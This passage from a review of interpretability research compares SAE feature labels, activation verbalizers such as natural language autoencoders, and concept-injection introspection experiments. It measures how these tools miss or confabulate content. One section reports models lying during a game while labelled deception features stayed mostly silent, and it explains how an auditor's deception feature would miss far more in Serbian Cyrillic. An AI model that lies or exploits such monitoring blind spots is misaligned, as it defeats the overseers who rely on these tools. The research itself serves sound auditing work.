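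Karne suggests that the misses reflect how often each language and script appears in the model's training text. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate puts Serbian usage at roughly 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, but these figures describe the web, not Gemma's training data. The SAE could also be the cause, since features that respond reliably to English reduce its average loss more if most of its training text is English.

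Cyrillic text also breaks into more tokens, about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0 for Serbian Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two scripts' feature sets overlapped, so it is unlikely to be the cause of the script gap. However, Karne tested its effect on the overlap, not on the miss rates.

### Whether the feature or the label is at fault

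Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite each labeled the features, and the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was almost the same with both (1.35 and 1.36). Karne concludes that the fault lies in the features, not the labelers. The agreement is less informative than it looks, though, because a label affects the miss rate only by deciding whether a feature stays in the test, and the ratios were similar when Karne skipped that filter. The miss rates measure how consistently features respond to a meaning, and rewording every label would not change them as long as each label was still about content.

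Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described their feature's top-activating examples. But the labeled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 missed sentences and partly present in another 10. It was absent from the other 25, so the label gave no reason to expect the feature to be active on any version of those sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

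In the 35 cases where the concept was at least partly present, the feature seems narrower than its label because it misses content the label covers. In the other 25, the label seems to describe only part of what the feature responds to. Karne made these judgments alone and knew which script each feature had missed, so the proportions are rough.

The study therefore supports the claim that a label can name the right concept but misstate how much the feature covers. It isn't evidence that explainers choose concepts that are too common or too concrete, because most of the concepts were ordinary, such as tourism and musical instruments, and the rare part was the language or script. Giving the explainer passages in more languages, as Karne suggests, might not reveal the gap, because an explainer usually receives only passages that activate the feature. It would also need translations that don't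 activate the feature.

### An auditor searching for deception

If Karne's hypothetical "deception" feature, which was not part of the test, had the average miss rates for layer 53, it would miss about 73 of 1,000 deceptive passages in reworded English and about 346 of 1,000 in Serbian Cyrillic. If an auditor used it to search a model's conversations, a lack of alerts in Serbian would be much weaker evidence of honesty than a lack of alerts in English.

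Such a feature can also fail in English. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), models lied during a game while features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed mostly inactive. Of the features the researchers expected to respond, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. The features may respond to text about deception rather than to a model's own lying, a difference Templeton and colleagues also warn about.

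When one feature doesn't activate, others may still carry the information. Karne notes that a more general feature may activate instead, and with absorption, a more specific one can take over. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect deception in a Gemma-2 model, using either its raw activations or its SAE features. The SAE features worked about as well as the raw activations, though often slightly worse. The SAE had therefore kept most of the signal, but an auditor who watched a single labeled feature could still miss it. The auditor would first need to test that feature on known examples of deception in every language and setting that the audit covers.

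## Models trained to put activations into words

A verbalizer receives an activation and can describe it in any words, without needing a dictionary of features or passages from a corpus. This means it can mention a concept too rare to have its own feature, but it can also write things that the activation doesn't support, and current verbalizers often do.

### Questions with known answers

Training a verbalizer requires questions with known answers. LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, gets these questions and answers from instructions. The researchers put an instruction into a prompt, record the model's activations, and train the verbalizer to answer questions about those activations. In one example, the verbalizer is asked how the assistant will express itself, and the correct answer is that the assistant will often use metaphors from art and design.

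*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a wider mix of tasks. An activation oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model it describes. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, and the researchers add one activation at each placeholder. The oracle learns to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify text, and predict the words just before or after the token an activation came from. It can also take an SAE feature's direction as input, which would produce a label without any examples.

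Oracles often give vague or invented answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, the layers and how activations were inserted, but the oracles became only marginally more capable. An oracle can also fail on content that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the oracle's ability to turn it into the intended answer. When that ability is missing, the oracle is likely to make a default guess, like a describer with weak evidence.

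Oracles also don't indicate which answers are guesses. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. Listing the possible answers and having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. This should help with rare concepts if the auditor thinks to list them, because the oracle then scores them even if it would never have written them unprompted.

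### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can answer a question correctly without learning anything from the activation beyond the text that produced it. It does this by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that common tests can't rule this out. The researchers asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A LatentQA verbalizer built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 64% across six kinds of fact. The Llama model also averaged 64% when it read the text and the question, with no activations.

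They then built a test in which the verbalizer's own knowledge would be wrong. They invented 72 people, trained the target model on biographies of them, and recorded its activations on the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. The test had three versions:

- In the first, a person's details fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the second, they shuffled the details, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
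- In the third, the names and details are all made up, with countries such as Veloria and sports such as Zephyrball.

The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When the verbalizers were given activations from the model trained on shuffled details, their answers fit the original, stereotypical details better than the details the model had learned.

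The target model had learned the made-up facts, but it may not retrieve someone's favorite drink while processing "My name is". If so, the activation didn't contain the answer, and no verbalizer could have found it there. The verbalizer still produced answers, and they drifted toward what is typical for the name. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the wrong answers were also more common overall.

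### Training by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no questions or answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training minimizes

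loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, both scaled to length 1. The loss for one activation is 0 if the two match exactly and 2 if they are at right angles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

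Both models start as copies of the target model, but an untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start by training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads text snippets cut off at random points and, for each one, lists the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

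In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favors the ones that the reconstructor most accurately converts back into the activation. The reconstructor trains at the same time, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

NLAs can name concepts that don't appear in the nearby text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations, as in the classic example of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No text produced the resulting vector, yet 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" here), and they almost never named the subtracted one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*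 applied NLAs to models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

### The right dynasty and the wrong king

NLA descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may write that the text mentions a particular king of that dynasty when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these errors confabulations.

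In one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described activations from ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out each claim about the document, checked it against the text and rated how specific it was. The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the document. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the text didn't mention.

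Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested two ways of spotting false claims. First, they deleted a claim from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Second, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions mainly for themes and give more weight to details that appear at several tokens.

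The warm start may be one cause of the invented details. The instructions tell Claude to be specific and invite it to include examples from the text. Claude can see the text, but the verbalizer gets only an activation, which may not contain those examples. Imitating Claude's summaries could therefore teach the verbalizer to supply details whether or not the activation contains them.

The later training does little to correct a bad warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* warm-started an NLA on entirely implausible statements. That NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of the statements it wrote were implausible.

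### Counting the false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a typical description is false. A judge model split each description into separate claims and marked each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported (having no basis in it). The judge had to quote the relevant passage for the first two verdicts. Lek and colleagues left out predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation, which can't be checked against the source text.

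They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, then trained three of their own with the same method and three with Flow-NLA, their modified version of it. The table gives the share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported and the share of each description's tokens those claims took up. It also shows how accurately another model could answer questions about the source, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

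| Model described | NLA | False or unsupported claims | Share of tokens | Accuracy from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Released | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Released | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained | 83.7% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained | 77.8% | 44.2% | 84.2% |
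| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 81.3% | 41.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 78.4% |

More than three quarters of the checkable claims from each released NLA were false or unsupported, but the descriptions were informative. A model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

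In one of their examples, the source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name. The NLA's description correctly conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name, but gets the name wrong. It gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then the last name as "Scott Gellell", then the full name as "Tracy Ellzell". "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell", so the description seems to retain some trace of the spelling.

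Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues found that it rose, and that an index combining false claims and writing defects had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with FVE during training. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. The rise was also small compared with the total rate, which increased by at most about 11 percentage points after the warm start and ended near 80%. Roughly two thirds or more of the claims were therefore already false or unsupported before reconstruction training began.

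A claim can also be false about the text and still reflect something in the activation. A model reading about Korean records might well represent the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* by association. The verbalizer's only error would then be claiming that the text mentions it. The percentages measure how accurately the descriptions report the text, not how well they match the model's internal state.

### Why a false detail can improve reconstruction

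The loss compares the original activation with its reconstruction and doesn't measure whether the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can contain that information too.

A hypothetical example shows how this rewards a description for making up a king. Suppose a text has just named an obscure Joseon king, and the activation clearly encodes the dynasty and the fact that a king was named, but not which one. If the original and reconstructed activations are both scaled to length 1, the error is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity.

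| Description | Similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Joseon history | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Joseon history, naming the wrong king | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Joseon history, naming the right king | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Naming the wrong king reduces the error because activations for different Joseon kings are similar, and any of their names indicates that the text has just mentioned one. An accurate but less specific phrase, such as "a king has just been named", would reduce the error as much only if the reconstructor could turn it into an activation as close to the original.

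The same numbers show which king the verbalizer should name. If a name is right with probability p, the expected error is

0.40 − 0.20p

This is lowest for the king most likely to appear in such a text. The loss can therefore reward the verbalizer for inventing a detail and choosing a common one, much as weak evidence favors a common answer under Bayes' rule. The verbalizer can supply the king's name because it started as a copy of a language model that was trained on text about Korean history. The same kind of background knowledge produced stereotypical answers in Li and colleagues' test.

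The invented similarities are based on the assumption that the reconstructor can't easily distinguish one king from another, and some evidence suggests that reconstructors are poor at such distinctions. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's reconstructor to compare descriptions. In all 320 comparisons, the description written for an activation matched it better than descriptions of other activations did. But when the original description was compared with a copy that had one false claim edited in, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time over 35 comparisons, which is within the range that chance could produce. The test treats the NLA's original description as true, but if that description already contained several false claims, as Lek and colleagues' figures suggest, one more might make little difference.

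### A reward for partial information

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that the reconstructor must give a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly places it on the east-west line. This rules out half the options, but the average of east and west is zero, so the expected error of the best guess is still 2 and the description gets no reward for being correct.

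In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description along with a copy of the activation that has random noise added, and it has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description rules out north and so improves the estimate. The verbalizer's reward adds up the results over many noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, E is the average over random noise, and λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which ranges from −8 to 8. In the compass example, the true description raises the expected reward by about log 2, or one bit, the information gained by ruling out half of the equally likely options.

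Compared with the retrained ordinary NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced the share of false or unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points, while its descriptions remained about as informative. This may be because it gives credit for partial truths such as "a king has just been named", but Lek and colleagues don't show this, and they caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed. The new reward still doesn't check claims against the text, and more than 60% of claims were still false or unsupported.

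### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a direct reward for accuracy. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds, then for 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9. Opus compared the description's claims with the preceding text and several possible continuations. The score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. After these rounds, a substantially larger share of the claims about the text was accurate. The only clear loss was that the NLAs less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected.

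Using the accuracy reward throughout training also reduced false claims, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer. One source text is an announcement for a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which is true but could apply to thousands of texts. With only 50 rounds of the reward, Opus's vagueness rating rose from 3.2 to 3.6.

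The long training produced vague text even though the scoring instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. The instructions also penalized wrong details heavily, so a verbalizer that couldn't tell Cornell from Berkeley would have lost more by guessing than by leaving the name out. Under the reconstruction loss, naming the wrong university can be better than naming none. That loss therefore pushes a poorly informed verbalizer toward invented details, while the scoring instructions push it toward phrases such as "institutional recognition element". Neither kind of text reliably indicates how concrete the activation's content is.

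### Are the invented details too common?

A description has false precision if it gives more detail than the activation supports. This error is different from drift toward common concepts, though the two can occur together. Suppose a text mentions King Danjong, who reigned briefly as a boy, and the description names King Sejong, the most famous king of the dynasty. The description has drifted toward a more common name, and it also has false precision if the activation showed only that the text had named some king. If the text mentions no king, naming Sejong is false precision but not drift, because Sejong has not replaced a less common correct name.

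The published examples are mixed. "Kristopher Ellis" is made of more ordinary names than "Di'Jonn Grizzell", but "Gellell" is hardly a name. UC Berkeley is about as famous as Cornell, and Loyola Chicago is less famous. *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is a rare phrase in English, but it names what is probably the best-known source of its kind.

Nobody seems to have scored the invented details for frequency or concreteness. The nearest measurement is a control by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who used sets of 20 models, each trained to hide a different everyday word, such as "moon", "salt" or "flag". They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each trained model and had an NLA describe the difference. They counted how often the descriptions named a word that a different model was hiding.

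Most of the words were rarely mentioned falsely, but "book" appeared in 40% of cases when the Qwen models were hiding other words, and "song" was also frequent. A case counts if any of its four sampled descriptions contains the word, so the rate for a single description is lower. Both words look like default guesses, but this may have little to do with how common they are. NLA descriptions usually open by naming a genre or format, and "book" and "song" are the two words on the list that name kinds of text. All 20 hidden words are common, so the experiment couldn't show a drift from rare words to common ones.

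Such a default also weakens the advice to trust recurring claims. A verbalizer that writes "book" about almost anything will write it at many tokens of the same text. An auditor would need to check whether a claim recurs more often for the text under study than for unrelated texts.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also checked for a shift toward concrete words. They gave NLAs extra training with a bonus for naming the hidden word, which could have simply taught them to mention more concrete nouns. For Qwen, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models left out of training, while mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. The NLA had therefore become better at reading the differences. But nearly all the hidden words name things people can see, touch or do, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an abstract word like "justice".

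Lek and colleagues' method could supply the missing measurement. When their judge marks a claim as contradicted, it also quotes the contradicting passage, so the invented detail and the true one often appear side by side. A researcher could look up how common each is and average the differences over thousands of pairs. Concreteness would be harder to compare, because the standard ratings leave out names, and many of the invented details are names. The two details would also have to be equally specific. Otherwise, a verbalizer that merely added unsupported details would seem biased toward the concrete, since a king, for example, is easier to picture than a dynasty.

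## What models name when they misidentify an injected concept

In a concept injection experiment, the researchers choose the concept, so they know the right answer in every trial. This lets them measure a bias that the evidence on feature labels and NLAs only suggests. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large models and found that the wrong answers were, on average, more concrete than the injected concepts. In one model, about three quarters of the wrong answers were "apple".

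### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the experiment with Anthropic's Claude models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give an exact recipe, which they used on Google's Gemma-3-27B:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at one layer, on the last token of the prompt.
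2. Do the same for 100 unrelated nouns and average the results.
3. Subtract that average from the activation for bread. The difference is the vector for the concept.
4. Start a new conversation and add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations at the same layer while it answers a question about its own state.

In symbols, the vector and the altered activation are

v = h(bread) − average of h(unrelated nouns)

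h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation and α is the strength of the injection. Subtracting the average removes what all such prompts share, like the fact that someone has asked for information.

If the injection strength α is too small, the injection has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. The same α can also have very different effects at different layers. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. They therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so 0.2 means adding a vector a fifth as long as the activation.

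In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind, and will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials. The researcher fixes the model's reply in advance as "Ok", then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In Lindsey's successful trials, the model reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything it could have inferred the concept from.

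The vector may contain more than the word the researchers put in the prompt. A vector for "justice" might hold more about courts than about fairness, so a reply of "courtroom" would describe it better than the ratings suggest. One way to check is to add the vector while the model writes ordinary text. In *Latent Introspection*, adding the vector for cats made the model start talking about cats.

### 821 nouns in two models

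Lederman and Mahowald tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 50 concepts from Lindsey's study, including "algorithms", "peace" and "xylophones", and on 771 other common English nouns. They injected each concept at a range of layers, with strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and 7 to 10 for Llama. They excluded weaker injections in Llama because it detected fewer than a quarter of them even at the best layer. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and smaller model, graded whether each reply was coherent, reported detecting a thought, and named the right concept.

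Neither model ever claimed to detect a thought in the control trials, which had no injection. When there was one, Qwen reported it in roughly 30% to 60% of trials at the more effective settings, but it usually couldn't name the concept. The wrong names had a clear favorite:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Concreteness of wrong answers compared with injected concepts | 4.06 against 3.70, without "apple" (d = 0.30) | higher (d = 0.25) |
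| Frequency of wrong answers compared with injected concepts | | higher (d = 0.41) |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. For Qwen, a difference of 0.36 points divided by a spread of about 1.2 points gives a d of 0.30. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped with the same spread, a random wrong answer from Qwen is more concrete than a random injected concept about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. For Llama, the figures are about 57% for concreteness and 61% for frequency. These shifts are modest and would be hard to notice from a few replies.

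The shift remains when "apple" is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single word, but leaving it out also removes most of what someone reading Qwen's answers would see. If "apple" counts as a 5 on the concreteness scale, Qwen's wrong answers average about 4.8 with it included. That is 1.1 points above the injected concepts, compared with 0.36 without it. "Apple" therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total shift.

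Lederman and Mahowald also looked at valence, meaning how pleasant people find a word, and describe the typical wrong guess as concrete, positive and prototypical. "Apple" has all three properties, so we can't tell from its popularity as a wrong guess which of them matters. A model that favored pleasant words would choose "apple" over "corpse" even if it had no preference for concrete words.

### What the guesses are compared with

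Failure on abstract concepts can't account for all of the shift toward concrete words in Qwen's wrong answers. Words drawn at random from the whole pool would have an average concreteness of 3.76, but Qwen's wrong answers averaged 4.06 even without "apple". The remaining 0.30 points come from which words the model chose.

But the model could name words outside the pool, which is an unusual sample of English. All 771 added nouns have at least five letters, which excludes words like "dog", "sun" and "love". Short words tend to be more common than long ones, so a model that picked everyday nouns at random might name more frequent words than those in the pool, even with no preference for frequent words. This could inflate Llama's frequency shift. On the other hand, the added nouns are already common, which leaves less room for the model's answers to be more common.

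"Apple" is not among the 821 concepts, so Qwen could never be exactly right when it answered "apple". These trials can't show whether it would give that answer more often if the injected concept were "apple".

The grading matters even more, because Haiku was instructed to be very lenient and to accept "anything in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct. "Hamburger" counted as correct for the injected concept "food", although it is more concrete, and "weather" counted as correct for "lightning", although it is less concrete. The wrong answers therefore include only words with no clear connection to the concept.

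The main worry with feature labels is a near miss, such as "courts overturning rulings" for a feature that responds to any reversed decision. Under Haiku's instructions, most such answers would have counted as correct and been excluded from the comparison. Scoring the accepted answers that differ from the injected word could measure this drift, but the published shifts don't include those answers.

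The share of wrong answers that are "apple" also depends on which trials are counted. It is 74.8% across all of Qwen's wrong answers, but above 85% for injections at layers 20 to 35 with strengths of 5 to 6. In Llama, it rarely exceeds 40% at any setting. The average concreteness of the injected concepts also varies: it is 3.76 in the full pool and 3.70 in the comparison with Qwen's wrong answers. These differences don't reverse the shift, but a different mix of layers and strengths would change its size.

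### Where "apple" comes from

Word frequency doesn't explain why the models favor "apple". Lederman and Mahowald looked for a better explanation by asking both models 80 questions without injecting a concept and measuring the probability that the first token of each reply would be "apple".

| Request | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Name a word. | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | under 0.01% |
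| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | under 0.01% |
| Say a word. | 21.3% | 0.01% |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | under 0.01% |
| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| What word are you thinking of? | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Qwen's probability of saying "apple" falls from 97% to 2% when the prompt changes from "Name a word" to "Pick a random word". The word's frequency in English doesn't explain the drop, since it is the same for both prompts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen treats "apple" as a prototypical word. The familiar alphabet-book line "A is for apple" may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested that.

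The injection prompt could easily bring out this habit. The prompt describes the thought as being about "a specific word", so once Qwen has claimed to detect a thought, it has almost been told to name a word. A prompt that mentioned a topic or a feeling might produce a different default. The experiment can't distinguish a general preference for concrete concepts from a preference for concrete words when the task is to name a word.

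This explanation doesn't work for Llama. "Apple" was its most common wrong answer too, although it almost never says "apple" when asked for a word. Even after "Name a fruit", the probability of "apple" is only 1.6%, compared with 88.5% after the bare phrase "A fruit:". Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection itself may create conditions that favor the word, or that Llama arrives at it in some other way.

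Results from Qwen give some support to the first idea. To check whether injections make a model say yes to everything, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen 20 unrelated questions while injecting ten concepts it was good at detecting, such as "effect", "editor" and "situation". When asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, Qwen answered no without an injection, but yes in 22.7% of 750 trials with one. For the other 17 questions to which it normally answered no, the rate stayed below 3%. None of the ten concepts is related to fruit, and the question doesn't ask for a word, so the habit shown in the table can't fully explain even Qwen's answers. Llama, whose "apple" answers most need such an explanation, said yes to the fruit question only 0.7% of the time.

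Lederman and Mahowald's controls can't show what the models would name with nothing injected, because the models always denied detecting anything. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues overcame these denials in Gemma-3-27B, using a version of the task that also includes an image. They compared the model's activations just before it answered yes or no about an injection, and built a vector pointing from "no" toward "yes". Adding this vector in control trials, where no concept was injected, made the model claim a thought 83% of the time. The thoughts it named included "apple" and "happiness".

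Gemma also names apples in the text-only task. Macar and colleagues number their trials in the prompt, and they found that "Trial 30" reliably makes the model report a thought about apples, apparently without any injection, so they used only numbers from 1 to 10.

Models from three different companies all default to "apple" when they misidentify an injected concept. This may be because their developers trained them on similar text or on other models' answers. Another wrong answer, "happiness", is as pleasant as "apple" but abstract, so a default to pleasant, typical words would explain both answers and a default to concrete words would not.

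In other settings, models default to abstract concepts, such as "programming" and "truth" in *Latent Introspection*, where the model picked from a list of nine. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues saw an even clearer tendency toward abstract answers when they reworded their prompt and showed Gemma pictures of objects without injecting anything. The model claimed an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, naming "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller model, behaved similarly under the original prompt, with answers such as "ripe" for the apple and "happy" for the dog.

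The format probably encourages these answers. The model has to name the object in the picture and then a thought, which the prompt presents as separate. Repeating "apple" would make little sense, so the model would naturally name an association, and physical objects often have abstract associations. The drift toward concrete words in Lederman and Mahowald's trials may also depend on their prompt.

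### A default or a distorted reading

A shift toward concrete words could arise in two ways. The model's answer might be a default guess unaffected by the injected concept, or it might reflect part of the concept and name something related but more concrete. A mistaken self-report contains information about the injected concept only in the second case.

The two accounts can produce the same average shift. Suppose one model always names words with a concreteness of 4.06, whatever the concept. Another moves each concept 28% of the way toward the top of the scale. Both show Qwen's shift of 0.36 for a concept rated 3.70, but they differ for other concepts:

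| Concreteness of the injected concept | Answer from a default | Answer from a distorted reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.06 (+2.06) | 2.83 (+0.83) |
| 3.70 | 4.06 (+0.36) | 4.06 (+0.36) |
| 4.90 | 4.06 (−0.84) | 4.93 (+0.03) |

If models fell back on a default answer, their wrong answers would have the same average concreteness for abstract and concrete concepts, and very concrete concepts would get answers less concrete than themselves. Lederman and Mahowald found no relationship between the injected concepts and the wrong guesses, which fits a default. But this finding is less informative because the grading was lenient, and answers clearly related to the concept had already counted as correct.

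Lederman and Mahowald's timing evidence avoids part of this problem because it compares right and wrong answers. They repeated the Qwen trials four more times at the settings that produced the most "apple" answers, and counted how many words the model wrote before it named a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 11 to 13 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. They interpret this as the model quickly answering "apple" by default unless the injection is strong enough to change its answer.

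They add that Qwen was right in every repetition for only 9 of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. That number is less informative than it seems, because any describer with a low success rate will rarely be right every time. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being right, we would expect fewer than one of the 6,568 combinations to be right all four times. The more useful finding is that Qwen detected injected concepts consistently across repetitions but did not name them consistently.

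In a third experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Normally it continues while the model writes its answer and keeps pushing the text toward the concept, so the model may write "volcano" for the same reason it would in any other conversation. With the injection stopped early, Qwen claimed to detect a thought about as often as before but named the right concept far less often, especially for injections in the middle and late layers. Many of its correct names under continued injection therefore depended on the push during writing, and don't show that it had recognized the concept when it first reported a thought.

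In the *priming* experiment, they also gave the model a hint by replacing its fixed "Ok" with the concept itself, so that it appeared to have said "Blood" for no reason before the question. Correct naming improved by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen (from 10.5% to 30.9% at layer 65) and 13 in Llama (from 4.5% to 17.1% at layer 50). Claims of detection rose by 11 to 17 points in Qwen and 8 to 13 in Llama, but neither model claimed an injection when the odd word appeared without one. In Bayesian terms, the visible word raises the prior for the right answer, so a weak signal from the injection is more often enough to produce it. The result also fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that the models detect something unusual and then use other information to guess what it is.

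They call this kind of introspection *content-agnostic*, meaning the model can tell that something has happened without knowing what. They compare it to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often explain their own behavior with whatever cause seems plausible, because they can't observe the real one.

Gemma-3-27B fits this description less well. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected 150 concepts while the model processed a plain gray image, and it detected and exactly named 31.3% of them. To test how much of this came from the vector making the model more likely to say the word, they repeated the injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind. The model then named the concept 3.3% of the time. If the vector's effect on word choice were the whole explanation, the two rates should have been similar, so Gemma seems to use some information about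 the concept when asked about an injected thought. The other models that could follow both sets of instructions showed no such advantage.

In a further test, Gemma denied every injection when the question about the injection came before the one about the image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then added their "yes" vector, and the model claimed to notice a thought in 80% of the injection trials and correctly named the concept in 38.7%. With their usual prompt and no concept injected, the same vector had produced "apple" and "happiness". The vector doesn't supply a concept, so the model names the injected one if it can and a default otherwise. All 150 concepts were things that a picture can show, however, so nobody knows whether Gemma would do as well with an abstract concept such as "justice".

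A model can also have a strong default and still carry a good deal of information about the concept. *Latent Introspection* measured this as mutual information, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about what the researchers injected:

I = H(injected concept) − H(injected concept | answer)

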